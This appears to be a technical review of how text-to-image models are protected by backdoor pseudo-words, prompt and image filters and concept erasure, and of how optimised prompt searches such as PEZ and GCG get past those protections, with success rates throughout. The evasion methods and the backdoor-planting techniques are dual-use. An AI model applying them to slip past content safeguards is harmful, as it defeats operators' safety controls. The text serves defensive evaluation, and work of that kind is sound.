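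These results suggest that a substitute close to "fire" triggers the backdoor, while one far from it doesn't combine properly with the pseudo-word. Wu and colleagues argue that a substitute trained from a different starting point cannot work with the other words in the prompt. In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave a different reason, that two pseudo-words compete because each is trained to produce pictures of its own subject. That explanation would apply to any pair of pseudo-words, with or without a backdoor, but not to a string of ordinary tokens like the ones PEZ produces.

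The text score of the new pseudo-word is 0.2701 in the later paper but 0.2001 in the 2023 version, while the image score and both standard deviations are identical, so one of the two text scores is probably a typo. If 0.2001 is correct, the pseudo-word's pictures showed no more forbidden content than the PEZ pictures did, and there is much less evidence that the pseudo-word escaped the trigger.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues tests the dilemma better. They added random noise to the embedding of the censored word. With little noise, the backdoor worked as before. At a noise level of about 0.06, the similarity between the new pictures and those from the original word fell from over 0.7 to 0.55. Since the original word produces teapots, the teapots presumably disappeared. PSR remained high, however, so the flames did not come back. By the time the noisy embedding stopped triggering the backdoor,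 it no longer meant "fire".

The dilemma predicts this result, but only for random changes. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, a random step almost never leads towards another way of expressing the same thing. A search takes steps in chosen directions, so it might find a path where the prompt stops triggering the backdoor before it loses its meaning. PEZ doesn't search for such a path because its loss doesn't account for the block.

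Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that the method stops every unwanted picture. They argue that more roundabout phrases are less likely to produce the forbidden content. This is plausible for single words, for which they have data. But their tests only replace one word or short phrase with another. They don't include longer descriptions, such as one that mentions smoke and an orange glow but not fire, and a person could write many of these without using gradients.

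### Triggers that fire on a single character

A backdoor can respond to a single character and leave the same prompt unaffected when that character is absent. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) puts such backdoors into the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one example, the trigger is the Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin "o". A prompt about boats on a lake produces boats on a lake when typed normally, but when it contains the Cyrillic letter, the model draws the singer Rick Astley.

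The two letters have different codes, so the tokenizer gives the encoder different tokens. To build the backdoor, Struppek and colleagues copy the encoder and train the copy with two aims, which we can write as

$$L = -\cos\big(E(w),\tilde{E}(w)\big)-\beta\,\cos\big(E(y_t),\tilde{E}(p\oplus t)\big),$$

averaged over a batch of prompts. $E$ is the original encoder and $\tilde{E}$ the altered copy. The first term keeps the encoding of an ordinary prompt $w$ unchanged. The second makes a prompt $p$ with the trigger $t$ look like the target prompt $y_t$, for example "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and used 128 ordinary captions in each batch, with 32 triggered ones for each backdoor.

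The ordinary captions keep the trigger narrow because they contain the Latin "o" in all kinds of words, and the copy has to encode all of them as before. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 of these backdoors into one encoder, each with its own character and target. When they searched for images with that encoder and changed only one character of the query, the results were close to the corresponding target each time. The encoder evidently distinguished the triggers, even though many of the characters look alike to a person.

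A synonym won't necessarily set off such a trigger, and a Cyrillic letter has no obvious synonym. PEZ would neither favor nor exclude the letter unless it happened to improve the score.

Struppek and colleagues also use whole words as triggers, and suggest using the method for censorship. The copy then learns to encode a prompt with an unwanted word as if the word were missing. In their examples, remapping a word affects only the prompts that contain it, and they warn that other wordings may still lead to the concept. A block on "fire" made this way would therefore have much the same weakness as a word list. The ordinary captions in the training data probably include some with "flame" or "blaze", and the copy learns to encode those as usual.

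The two methods probably differ for two reasons. THEMIS uses no examples of nearby words that should keep their normal effect, whereas Struppek and colleagues train on a wide range of ordinary captions. Struppek and colleagues can also adjust the whole encoder, while the publisher of a pseudo-word has only a single vector, which may be too little to separate "fire" from "flame". An attacker hiding a backdoor wants a narrow trigger so that nobody discovers it by accident, but a publisher blocking a concept benefits from the imprecision of THEMIS, as long as it does not ruin too many harmless prompts.

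### How PEZ did at finding planted triggers

When a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the searcher has the reverse problem of trying to set it off. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("Trojan" means backdoor) tested this on language models, so its results apply to image models only indirectly. The organisers trained a language model to respond to 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Participants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

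*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores, which both depend on overlapping word sequences and range from 0 to 1. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers, and REASR measures whether the submitted strings make the model write the target text.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
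| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

PEZ hardly ever produced the target text, and its recall was lower than random guessing. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 because some words would match.

PEZ may have done poorly more because of how the organisers ran it than because of the algorithm itself. The published version of GCG did almost as badly, but the winning team's modified version made the model write nearly all the target texts. One team also found that a search went much faster if it started from a trigger already known to work for a different target. PEZ was only a baseline, and nobody seems to have put as much work into improving it.

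Even the winning team's recall of the planted triggers was no better than that of random sentences, although its strings worked almost every time. The model evidently responded to many strings that the organisers had not planted, which Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers. Some of these worked better than the planted ones. A search that started from a planted trigger could easily move to a better string nearby, although this took more steps in the final test models.

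The trigger in THEMIS spreads too, but this is a milder case because the unlisted words that set off the backdoor are at least related to the listed ones. In the language models, the strings that worked often had little in common with the planted triggers. If pseudo-words also have unintended triggers unlike the intended ones, a PEZ string might produce a teapot for reasons unrelated to fire, and its distance from the word "fire" would not predict whether it produced one.

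## Do filters that read embeddings or images catch what word lists miss?

Filters that read embeddings or images catch many of the prompts that word lists miss. The model usually draws a fire only if the text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding that represents fire, and an embedding filter checks that same encoder's output. In published tests, embedding filters stop optimised strings more reliably than ordinary rewording. The result depends heavily on where the operator sets the threshold, and a strict threshold also rejects harmless prompts.

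Word lists are a weak baseline. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) benchmarked safety measures for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With a keyword filter, the risk ratio was 0.02 for plain prompts and between 0.10 and 0.64 for prompts altered by various methods to get past filters.

### Two thresholds on one scale

Suppose the model draws flames only if the prompt's similarity $s$ to "on fire" is at least $a$, and the filter rejects every prompt whose similarity is at least $b$. A string gets through with its flames only if

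$$a \le s < b.$$

If $b$ is no higher than $a$, no such string exists, and a longer search won't help. PEZ is poorly suited to this search because its loss only rewards a higher $s$. In the toy example with the teapot, a filter at 0.85 left only "candle".

A real model has no sharp threshold $a$. Flames might appear in a few pictures at a similarity of 0.7 and in nearly all of them at 0.9, so a cautious operator has to set $b$ below the lowest similarity that ever produces flames.

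The filter will also rarely store the searcher's exact phrase. Say the searcher wants "a tower on fire" and the filter stores a vector for "a burning building". If the phrase has a cosine of 0.94 to the stored vector, the two are 20° apart. A string with a cosine of 0.90 to the phrase is 25.8° from it. The angle between two vectors is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third, so the string is at most 45.8° from the stored vector, and its cosine with that vector is at least 0.70. A threshold of 0.65 catches every such string, but a threshold of 0.80 (36.9°) may let some through.

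Few strings would slip through by accident, however. Write the string as $u = 0.90\,t + 0.44\,r$ and the stored vector as $f = 0.94\,t + 0.34\,q$, where $t$ is the phrase and $r$ and $q$ are unit vectors at right angles to it. Then

$$u \cdot f = 0.85 + 0.15\,(r \cdot q).$$

In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so $r \cdot q$ is close to 0 and the similarity is about 0.85. The filter would catch the string even with a threshold of 0.80. To score lower, the string would have to differ from the phrase in a direction partly opposite to the stored vector, with $r \cdot q$ below about −0.3. Text embeddings aren't random, so this is only a rough guide.

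Prompt search can therefore recover a blocked concept only when the filter misses something the model can draw. The filter might use a different encoder from the diffusion model, or read only the prompt's summary vector when the diffusion model uses the embedding of every token. The operator might have raised the filter's threshold to avoid blocking harmless prompts. The filter might also not have been set up to check for that concept.

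### Comparing a prompt with a list of concepts

The obvious filter, which measures the cosine similarity between the prompt and a stored vector for each banned word, works badly. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) found in *Latent Guard* that raw CLIP similarity was hardly better than guessing when the prompt used a synonym for the banned word. The prompt's other words also affect its vector, so "a tower on fire" may well be closer to "a tower at dusk" than to "fire". The 0.94 in the calculation above was generous for a filter that stores single words.

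Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer on top of the text encoder. For each concept on the list, the layer uses cross-attention to weight the prompt's tokens by their relevance to that concept. With "fire" as the concept, most of the weight should fall on "fire" and little on "tower". The layer then outputs a vector for the concept and a concept-specific vector for the prompt. The system blocks the prompt if these two vectors are close enough for any concept on the list. Checking 578 concepts takes about a millisecond, and the operator can add a concept without retraining.

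To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about each concept and then rewrite each one as a harmless prompt with a similar scene. For "fire", a tower in flames might become a tower at sunset. Training pulls the unsafe prompt towards the concept and pushes the harmless version away. When the researchers left out the harmless versions, the AUC for synonyms (the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one) fell from 0.914 to 0.607, which suggests that the filter needs harmless examples as well as unsafe ones.

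They then tested 145 concepts that were on the list but had played no part in training:

| Method | Accuracy, banned word present | Accuracy, synonym | Accuracy, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 0.672 | 0.572 | 0.533 |
| Language model asked to judge | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.819 |

The test in the last column is similar to using PEZ against a word list. The researchers used a variant of GCG to replace the banned word with 20 other tokens, after excluding the 1,000 words closest to it. The optimised prompts seem to have kept the original content. On the in-distribution test prompts, image detectors flagged 22% of pictures from the optimised versions, compared with 23% from the originals. This is weak evidence, though, because the unchanged part of each prompt may have produced the flagged content.

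With an accuracy of 0.82, the filter still makes many mistakes, and the paper gives no single false-alarm rate. In the first column, half of the prompts are harmless and 13% of all decisions are wrong, so the filter may have rejected between 0% and 27% of the harmless prompts. These include the harmless twins, which are harder to judge than most prompts a service receives.

Accuracy drops sharply for concepts that are not on the filter's list. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the list, accuracy fell to 0.615 on synonyms and 0.571 on optimised text. A filter that lists "explosion" but not "fire" may therefore do little to block images of a burning tower.

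### Classifiers, and turning vectors back into words

Other filters don't need a list of concepts. *SafeGuider* uses a three-layer network that takes the summary vector and outputs a safety score. Its training data came from 19,860 prompts, of which 9,275 were harmless captions and the rest were reworded or optimised prompts for forbidden content.

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) translates the embedding back into text. It uses a language model trained on ordinary captions and their embeddings to write a caption from an embedding alone. If a PEZ string produces the embedding of "a tower on fire", the model should write something like "a tower on fire". The system then looks for listed words in the decoded text and compares that text with what the user typed. A large difference suggests that the prompt has a hidden meaning.

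Either check can catch a string of gibberish. A readable paraphrase such as "a tower in flames" resembles its decoded version, so only the word list can catch it, and only if the list contains "flames". Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues report an AUC between 0.98 and 0.999 on four sets of automatically generated prompts, but 0.93 on two sets written by people.

*SafeGuider* has the most useful comparison of these filters, but it isn't neutral because the paper promotes a competing method. The comparison includes text-moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The table gives results for prompts from outside SafeGuider's training data. The first two columns concern sexual content, and the third uses 2,000 captions from COCO.

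| Filter | Written by people, missed | Optimised, missed | Harmless captions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91% | 70% | 1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82% | 35% | 0.15% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85% | 63% | 1.25% |
| Open-source text classifier | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| GuardT2I | 25% | 11% | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 40% | 29% | 0.6% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Every filter missed fewer optimised prompts than prompts written by people. One reason may be that searches tend to leave in words that reveal the blocked concept unless someone excludes them.

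OpenAI's service shows how much the threshold matters. Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 for it on sexual prompts from the same human-written collection, which means it usually scored a sexual prompt above a harmless one. But in the *SafeGuider* test, it missed 91% of these sexual prompts and rejected only 1% of harmless captions. Presumably its threshold was set high to avoid blocking ordinary users, which leaves a wide gap between $a$ and $b$.

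The figures for GuardT2I are harder to reconcile. If it rejected 48% of harmless captions and missed 11% of optimised prompts, then it ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious in at least 5% of all pairs of one harmless and one optimised prompt (0.48 × 0.11), so its AUC could be at most 0.95. Yang and colleagues report 0.98 for optimised prompts from the same source. The two studies probably used different harmless prompts or set up the filter differently, and GuardT2I's two checks don't combine easily into one score. An operator should test such a filter on its own users' prompts before relying on either study's figures.

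A miss in this table doesn't mean the model drew the forbidden content. *InGuard* (2026), a study from Alibaba, ran prompts from the same human-written collection on five current image models, and at most 16% of the prompts produced sexual images. One set of optimised prompts, tuned on older versions of Stable Diffusion, succeeded in 1% to 26% of cases, depending on the model, while plain descriptions of real pictures succeeded in 31% to 77%. Old optimised prompts can therefore be both easier to detect and less effective than plain descriptions.

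### A search aimed at the filter

So far the searches have targeted only the encoder or the image model. Liu and colleagues warn that if they publish their filter, people can optimise strings against it too, but did not test this.

*SafeGuider* reports a test in which the researchers optimised prompts with full access to the image model and the filter. Their loss function combined the goals of producing the forbidden content and getting a safe score. They counted a success only if the prompt passed the filter and the picture showed the content.

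- With all the weight on the content, 0.46% of prompts succeeded, the same as without any further search.
- With all the weight on evasion, 7.34% of prompts passed the filter, but only 13% of those still produced the content, for an overall rate of about 1%.
- With equal weights, the rate reached its maximum of 1.84%.

This is the best evidence for the threshold argument. Most prompts that changed enough to pass the filter had lost the meaning it was meant to block, much as the noisy trigger words did in the THEMIS experiments. Yang and colleagues also report that prompts that got past GuardT2I produced much weaker images.

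However, this is a single experiment, run by the people who designed the filter, on one kind of content and with one type of search. The search optimised strings of tokens and did not look for natural paraphrases, on which the filter's error rate was higher. A rate of 1.84% per prompt also may not reassure an operator. If attempts were independent, someone who submitted 50 such prompts would have a 60% chance of at least one success, unless the operator noticed the failed attempts and stopped them.

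There is also the gap between the summary vector and the full matrix. The researchers took the matrix of a forbidden prompt and replaced its summary row with one from a harmless prompt. This fooled the filter, but they argue that nobody can type a prompt that produces such a matrix, because the encoder calculates all the rows together. That is convincing for this exact matrix. It doesn't rule out a string with a fairly harmless summary and some suspicious rows. *InGuard* narrows the gap by averaging all the rows before classification:

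$$\bar{e} = \frac{\sum_i m_i e_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the row for token $i$ and $m_i$ is 0 for padding and 1 otherwise. It also uses the image model's own encoder, so a string has no second encoder to exploit. An average can still dilute a single suspicious row in a long prompt.

### Repairing the prompt

An operator can edit a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it. SafeGuider tries removing tokens in different combinations and keeps a version with a high safety score and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. For "a photo of a tower on fire", it would probably drop "fire" and keep the tower. Editing took about 12 seconds on average, on top of 65 seconds to generate the image.

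InGuard changes the vectors instead. It stores embeddings for 34 concepts, including five cartoon characters by name in English and Chinese, and removes the part of a suspicious token's vector that points along the relevant ones. In the simplest case, with one stored direction $t$ and a string $u = 0.90\,t + 0.44\,r$, the operation is

$$u - (u \cdot t)\,t = 0.44\,r.$$

Everything that made the string resemble "fire" is gone, leaving only the remainder $r$, whatever it depicts. InGuard blends the old and new vectors according to how suspicious the token is, so borderline words change only partly.

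Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, use much the same tool as PEZ for the opposite purpose. They take the gradient of a text classifier, pick the tenth of the tokens to which it is most sensitive, and adjust those tokens' vectors until the classifier no longer flags the prompt. This produces a soft prompt, which an operator can use because they control the input to the diffusion model. A second version appends a learned suffix of 20 vectors to any prompt that the classifier flags. On 4,703 prompts from an online collection, a nudity detector made 659 detections in images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 after the edits and 38 with the suffix. People wrote these prompts, so the results are only weak evidence of how either version would handle optimised strings.

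According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), POSI, a language model trained to rewrite harmful prompts as safe ones, covers plain prompts but not optimised ones.

Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, correct unsafe images by scoring each one with a safety classifier and using the gradient to adjust both the text embedding and the noise. They then regenerate the image and repeat until the score is acceptable. Changing only the noise alters details but leaves the subject in place, while changing only the embedding tends to move the image too far from the request. The method doesn't depend on recognising particular wording in the prompt, but each round requires generating another full image.

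Repair makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets a picture, but it can also hide them. *SafeGuider* reports that 100% of harmless prompts produced an image, although its classifier had flagged 0.70% of one set and 0.15% of another, and those prompts produced an edited version of what the user had asked for.

### Judging the picture

In terms of the threshold argument, an image filter measures the outcome itself, so the only gap left is the filter's own error.

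That error can be large. In the *SafeGuider* table, Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter missed 29% of the optimised prompts. The figure is probably too high, because it counts every released picture as a miss, even if it showed nothing objectionable. But image filters, like concept lists, do miss concepts that nobody has included. This one was built for sexual content, and it let through 94% of a set of optimised prompts for other themes.

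A filter trained on photographs may also misjudge generated pictures. Liu and colleagues caution that this affects the detectors they used to evaluate their own system. A fire filter would probably misjudge sunsets, candles and orange street lamps, and perhaps flames drawn in an unusual style.

The Alibaba benchmark includes harmless cases that resemble blocked ones. Its operator blocks the cartoon character Doraemon but allows Nobita, from the same series, and "a round blue robot animal without ears", which looks similar to Doraemon. A user might write that description innocently or to get Doraemon, using the same words. Only the image shows whether the model drew Doraemon or a different robot, and the boundary between them still depends on the operator's policy.

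An image filter normally has to wait for the full picture, but InGuard checks halfway. The models it protects learn to move from noise at time 0 to a finished latent at time 1, and at each step they predict a velocity $v$. From a half-finished latent $x_t$, one can estimate the end point by continuing at the current velocity for the remaining time:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v.$$

In one example, the estimate shows a recognisable scene by the third of nine steps, while the latent still looks noisy. A classifier checks the estimate and stops generation if it finds something forbidden. Stopping after the fourth step saves the other five, or 56% of the work. InGuard reports savings of 50% to 56% on the requests it stops this way.

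The full InGuard system achieved a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five models. It disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than separate text and image classifiers did. These are the most recent results, but performance may be worse on unfamiliar prompts because the researchers trained and tested the prompt classifier on different parts of the same benchmark.

Combining text and image filters should help. If their errors were independent, a filter that misses 11% of optimised prompts and another that misses 29% would together miss only about 3%. The errors probably aren't fully independent when both filters rely on CLIP. Liu and colleagues still recommend using a word list, then Latent Guard, then a safer generation method and an image filter.

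### Gibberish as a warning sign

The high perplexity of PEZ strings can give them away even if nobody has given the filter the concept.

Optimised strings also have unusual embeddings. *SafeGuider* measures the difference between collections of prompts with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical collections. Reworded prompts were 0.496 away from harmless captions, and optimised strings were 0.993 away. This may partly explain the filter's excellent results on optimised prompts. All the gibberish in its training data came from searches for forbidden content, so the classifier could have learned to reject gibberish in general. This would be easy to test by running PEZ on harmless photographs, such as teapots and dogs, and counting how many of the resulting strings the filter flags, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

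Why the filter works matters mainly for false alarms. Some people run PEZ for innocent reasons, such as shortening a long prompt, and others write in a language for which the model that calculates perplexity is unreliable. GuardT2I's comparison of the typed and decoded text has a similar weakness, since the decoder may get details of a long or unusual prompt wrong. That might be one reason GuardT2I rejected so many ordinary captions.

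The captions in these tests are also tidier than real prompts. *SafeGuider* includes some harmless sentences with suspicious words, such as one about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones". But an operator can't use a false-alarm rate of 0.15% on descriptions of everyday photographs to predict how often a filter will block harmless strings of art-style keywords.

Even a filter with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if optimised prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is optimised, and a filter rejects 95% of those and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 prompts, it rejects 95 optimised ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten rejections are mistakes. An operator might therefore do better to send improbable prompts to a slower check, such as an image filter, than to refuse them.

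Averaging can also hide a short high-perplexity string in a long prompt. Perplexity is a geometric mean over tokens, so a 60-token prompt with eight tokens at 8,800 and the rest at 80 has an overall perplexity of only about 150. Scoring short stretches separately would reveal such strings, but it would also flag more surnames and brand names.

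## What can the search recover after a concept has been erased from the weights?

Token search can restore many concepts after a light erasure, but very few once the publisher has also hardened the model against optimised prompts. PEZ itself seems to have been tested only once in published work, on a hardened model, where its prompts restored an erased object in 3 of 200 attempts. Nobody seems to have reported its success rate on the same objects before hardening.

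Since an erased model refuses no prompt, the searcher may even type "fire".

### Two ways to edit the weights

One route is fine-tuning. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a common baseline, trains a copy of the model to steer away from a concept when the prompt names it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write its training target as

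$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_0(z_t,\emptyset)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(z_t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,\emptyset)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the phrase to erase, $\emptyset$ is an empty prompt, and $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen original model. The bracketed term is the phrase's effect on the picture, and $\eta$ sets how far the copy moves in the opposite direction.

The other route is a closed-form edit, usually of the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. For Unified Concept Editing (UCE), *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives the objective

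$$\min_W\;\sum_i\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\|^2+\sum_j\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2.$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix. The first sum sends each embedding $c_i$ on the erase list to a substitute $c_i^*$, and the second keeps the embeddings $c_j$ as they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the publisher needs no images or training steps.

The toy table of four words shows how such an edit spreads. Suppose we send fire (1, 0) to teapot (0, 1) and keep teapot unchanged. Flame is 0.90 times fire plus 0.436 times teapot, and the edit is linear, so "flame" now gives the image model 1.34 times the signal for teapot. "Candle" gives 1.4 times that signal. Both words have lost their meaning, although neither was on the list. If we add candle to the words to keep, no linear edit in two dimensions can meet all three constraints, and the formula returns a compromise. Real embeddings have 768 dimensions,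 which leaves room to erase "fire" and keep "candle", but strings whose embeddings lie between the two may then also keep part of their old effect.

ESD and UCE both depend on wording. ESD trains on prompts the publisher supplies, and UCE needs an embedding for every entry on the publisher's list. Publishers often keep this list short because erasing each new concept risks suppressing related ones. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of robust methods that remove "garbage truck" but also suppress "tow truck".

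Erasing only a short list of terms leaves gaps in what the erasure covers. *AEGIS* (2026) found that erasing nudity changed the model's noise predictions a lot for the erased name but only a little for a related concept. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) tests for such gaps with harmless paraphrases. For example, it erases "airplane" and then prompts the model with "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies".

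### Is the ability to draw it gone?

If a model draws something else for "fire" after the concept has been erased, it may have lost the ability to draw fire, or it may have lost only the link from the word to the image. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call these removal and avoidance in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used image classifiers to check whether the concepts came back.

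After UCE, plain prompts produced the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures. When the researchers used Textual Inversion to learn free vectors on the erased model, the rate rose to 71.2%, close to the unedited model's 78.0%. For a version of ESD that changes only cross-attention, the rate rose from 3.6% to 65.9%.

This doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. Textual Inversion can get a model to draw a teapot that wasn't in its training data, so the vector may have supplied the concept from the reference pictures. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by keeping the plain prompt and adding extra noise after each denoising step, which lets the picture depart further from its usual path. The concept reappeared in 21.9% of cases after UCE and 30.7% after the cross-attention version of ESD. They ran the test several times and kept the picture closest to the concept, which inflates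 these rates. But nothing in the input showed what the object looked like, so some of the ability must have survived.

### The rows after the last word

The text embedding of "a photo of a tower on fire" has 77 rows, with one for the start marker, seven for the words, and 69 for the end-of-text markers that fill the remaining space. Because the end rows come last, each can encode the whole sentence. A prompt such as "a tower that the firefighters reached too late" has no row for the word "fire", but its end rows may still represent a burning tower.

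The end rows of a prompt are very similar to one another, so removing most of them does little to block a concept. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) show this in *TRCE* with a prompt that implies nudity without naming it. The picture showed people in clothes when they set the image model's attention to all the end rows to zero, but the nudity returned when they left just one or two rows active.

Their closed-form edit therefore targets the first end row instead of the row for the concept's name. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four published sets of optimised prompts for nudity. On average, 53% of the prompts still worked when they edited only the name rows, compared with 9.8% when they edited only the end row. The name-row result may slightly understate how well other methods block these prompts, since UCE averaged 27% on the same four sets.

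### Erasing more than the name

Chen and colleagues also widen the list of names. A language model supplies 20 synonyms, which they put into 15 sentence templates to get 300 prompts, each with a harmless counterpart as its substitute. The number of synonyms matters a great deal:

| Synonyms | Optimised prompts that still work | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% | 10.90 |
| 5 | 30.9% | 11.17 |
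| 20 | 9.8% | 11.94 |
| 50 | 7.5% | 12.74 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of pictures by their features, much like KID. Here it measures how far pictures generated from COCO captions have moved from those of the original model. Longer synonym lists change these unrelated images more, and the change keeps growing after 20 synonyms, by which point most of the benefit has been reached.

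A second stage acts on the picture instead of the text. Chen and colleagues fine-tune the diffusion model's visual layers to steer the first half of the denoising steps towards a safe picture, because the model forms the outlines early. This lowers the average from 9.8% to 1.3%, while FID rises only from 11.94 to 12.08.

Saha and colleagues choose which names to erase by testing their effect in the diffusion model. They put every token in the vocabulary into a prompt such as "a photo of [token]" and record the direction in which it pushes the denoising. They then pick the tokens whose directions are most similar to the target's and discard those whose pictures don't consistently show the target, so "fruit" isn't erased when the target is "apple". A publisher can check all 49,152 single tokens this way, but not all the eight-token combinations that PEZ searches. Saha and colleagues therefore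 also learn free vectors that restore the concept, and erase those directions too unless they overlap with something the model should keep.

Other defences include the search in training. According to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), Receler adds small layers after each cross-attention layer and trains them with optimised prompts, while confining the change to the part of the picture where the concept appears. STEREO alternates between searching for prompts that restore the concept and erasing them. In tests by Lu and colleagues, free vectors restored the concept in only 6.3% of pictures after STEREO. But the classifiers recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of STEREO's pictures, compared with 75.0% after UCE, which is a large loss for a model that people want to use for other things.

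### Why a perfect match can fail

Suppose that erasure leaves the text encoder $E$ alone and turns the image model $G$ into $G'$. If PEZ finds a string $s$ that matches its target completely, so that $E(s)=E(\text{on fire})$ in every row, then

$$G'(E(s))=G'(E(\text{on fire})).$$

With the same starting noise, the string produces exactly the picture that the erased model produces for "on fire", so if that picture has no flames, the string won't recover them. As with the backdoor, a useful string must not match the phrase too closely.

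PEZ matches only the summary vector, which comes from the first end row. This could help the searcher when the edit targets only the name's row, because a string without the word "fire" may have no row that the edit changes much, while its end rows still represent a fire. It should hurt the searcher against TRCE, which edits that first end row. Both predictions are inferences from how the methods work, and they would be easy to test with PEZ strings.

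Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, come close to testing it with free vectors. They erased ten everyday objects, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried vectors learned for those objects on the unmodified model in the erased ones. The objects appeared in 41.2% of pictures after ESD and 35.7% after UCE. With vectors learned on the erased models themselves, the rate was over 90% for both. Erasure evidently suppresses much, but not all, of the effect of vectors learned on the original model. When the researchers added slight noise to the reference pictures, so that the vectors drifted from their usual position, the rates rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE.

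The backdoor in THEMIS also penalises closeness, but its flames did not appear even when noise had removed the teapot. In contrast, the drifting vectors of Weng and colleagues still produced the objects. One likely reason is that many erasure methods, unlike THEMIS, keep the edit narrow by deliberately protecting neighbouring concepts. In an erased model, the string also does not have to combine with a pseudo-word.

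*UnHype* (2026) presents an erasure method that is closer to the backdoor. A small network uses each prompt's summary vector to generate a change to the model's weights. Prompts with similar vectors are therefore suppressed similarly, so a PEZ string whose vector matches that of "on fire" should be suppressed almost as much as the phrase itself.

### What token searches restore

Weng and colleagues also tested a token search that, like PEZ, uses only the text encoder. For each object, they started from five phrasings with 30 random seeds each, which gave 150 prompts. They used an object detector to judge the pictures.

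| Input | Unmodified | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Token search, text encoder only | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Free vector from the unmodified model | – | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Free vector from the erased model | – | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

Only the second row is relevant to the question about typed strings. Token search more than doubled the rate for ESD and doubled it for UCE, but did not raise it for Receler. A search that perfectly matched the embedding of the plain name would not have changed the rates. This search targeted a somewhat different embedding, which may have taken it outside the region that ESD had changed. PEZ lacks that advantage when its target is the plain phrase.

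The comparison by Chen and colleagues covers nudity and uses fixed sets of prompts from earlier studies. The model is again Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the images are checked with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. RECE is a hardened form of UCE that repeatedly searches for embeddings that restore the concept and edits the weights to block them.

| Prompts | How the search worked | Unmodified | ESD | UCE | RECE | TRCE |
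|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | text encoder only | 79.0% | 58.5% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 1.4% |
| 79 | text encoder only | 59.5% | 50.6% | 13.9% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 151 | through a diffusion model | 84.0% | 82.7% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| 142 | through a diffusion model | 57.8% | 77.5% | 19.7% | 15.5% | 0.7% |

Of the 79 prompts in the set, 47 produced nudity with the unmodified model, 40 with ESD, 11 with UCE, 5 with RECE and 1 with TRCE. Hardening therefore helps, but the count fell more from ESD to UCE than from UCE to RECE.

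These low rates may make the newer methods look more robust than they are, since nobody optimised the prompts against them. In the last row, ESD does worse than the unmodified model, perhaps because the original search ran on a model that ESD had altered. Sun (2026), in *ActErase*, objects that TRCE has no explicit defence against optimised prompts, but tests with a fixed set of prompts can't show whether it needs one. Prompts can also lose their effect on another model. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) tested erasure on SDXL-Turbo, where some methods ranked very differently with optimised prompts than with ordinary ones, and attributes this to the poor transfer of optimised prompts between models.

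*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison because it keeps the erasure method fixed and changes only how training selects the starting noise. On nudity, a token search through the text encoder succeeded against ESD in 45.7% of cases before this change and 35.6% after it. The rate fell from 53.1% to 32.4% against EAP, another erasure method, and from an already low 1.4% to 0.4% against Receler.

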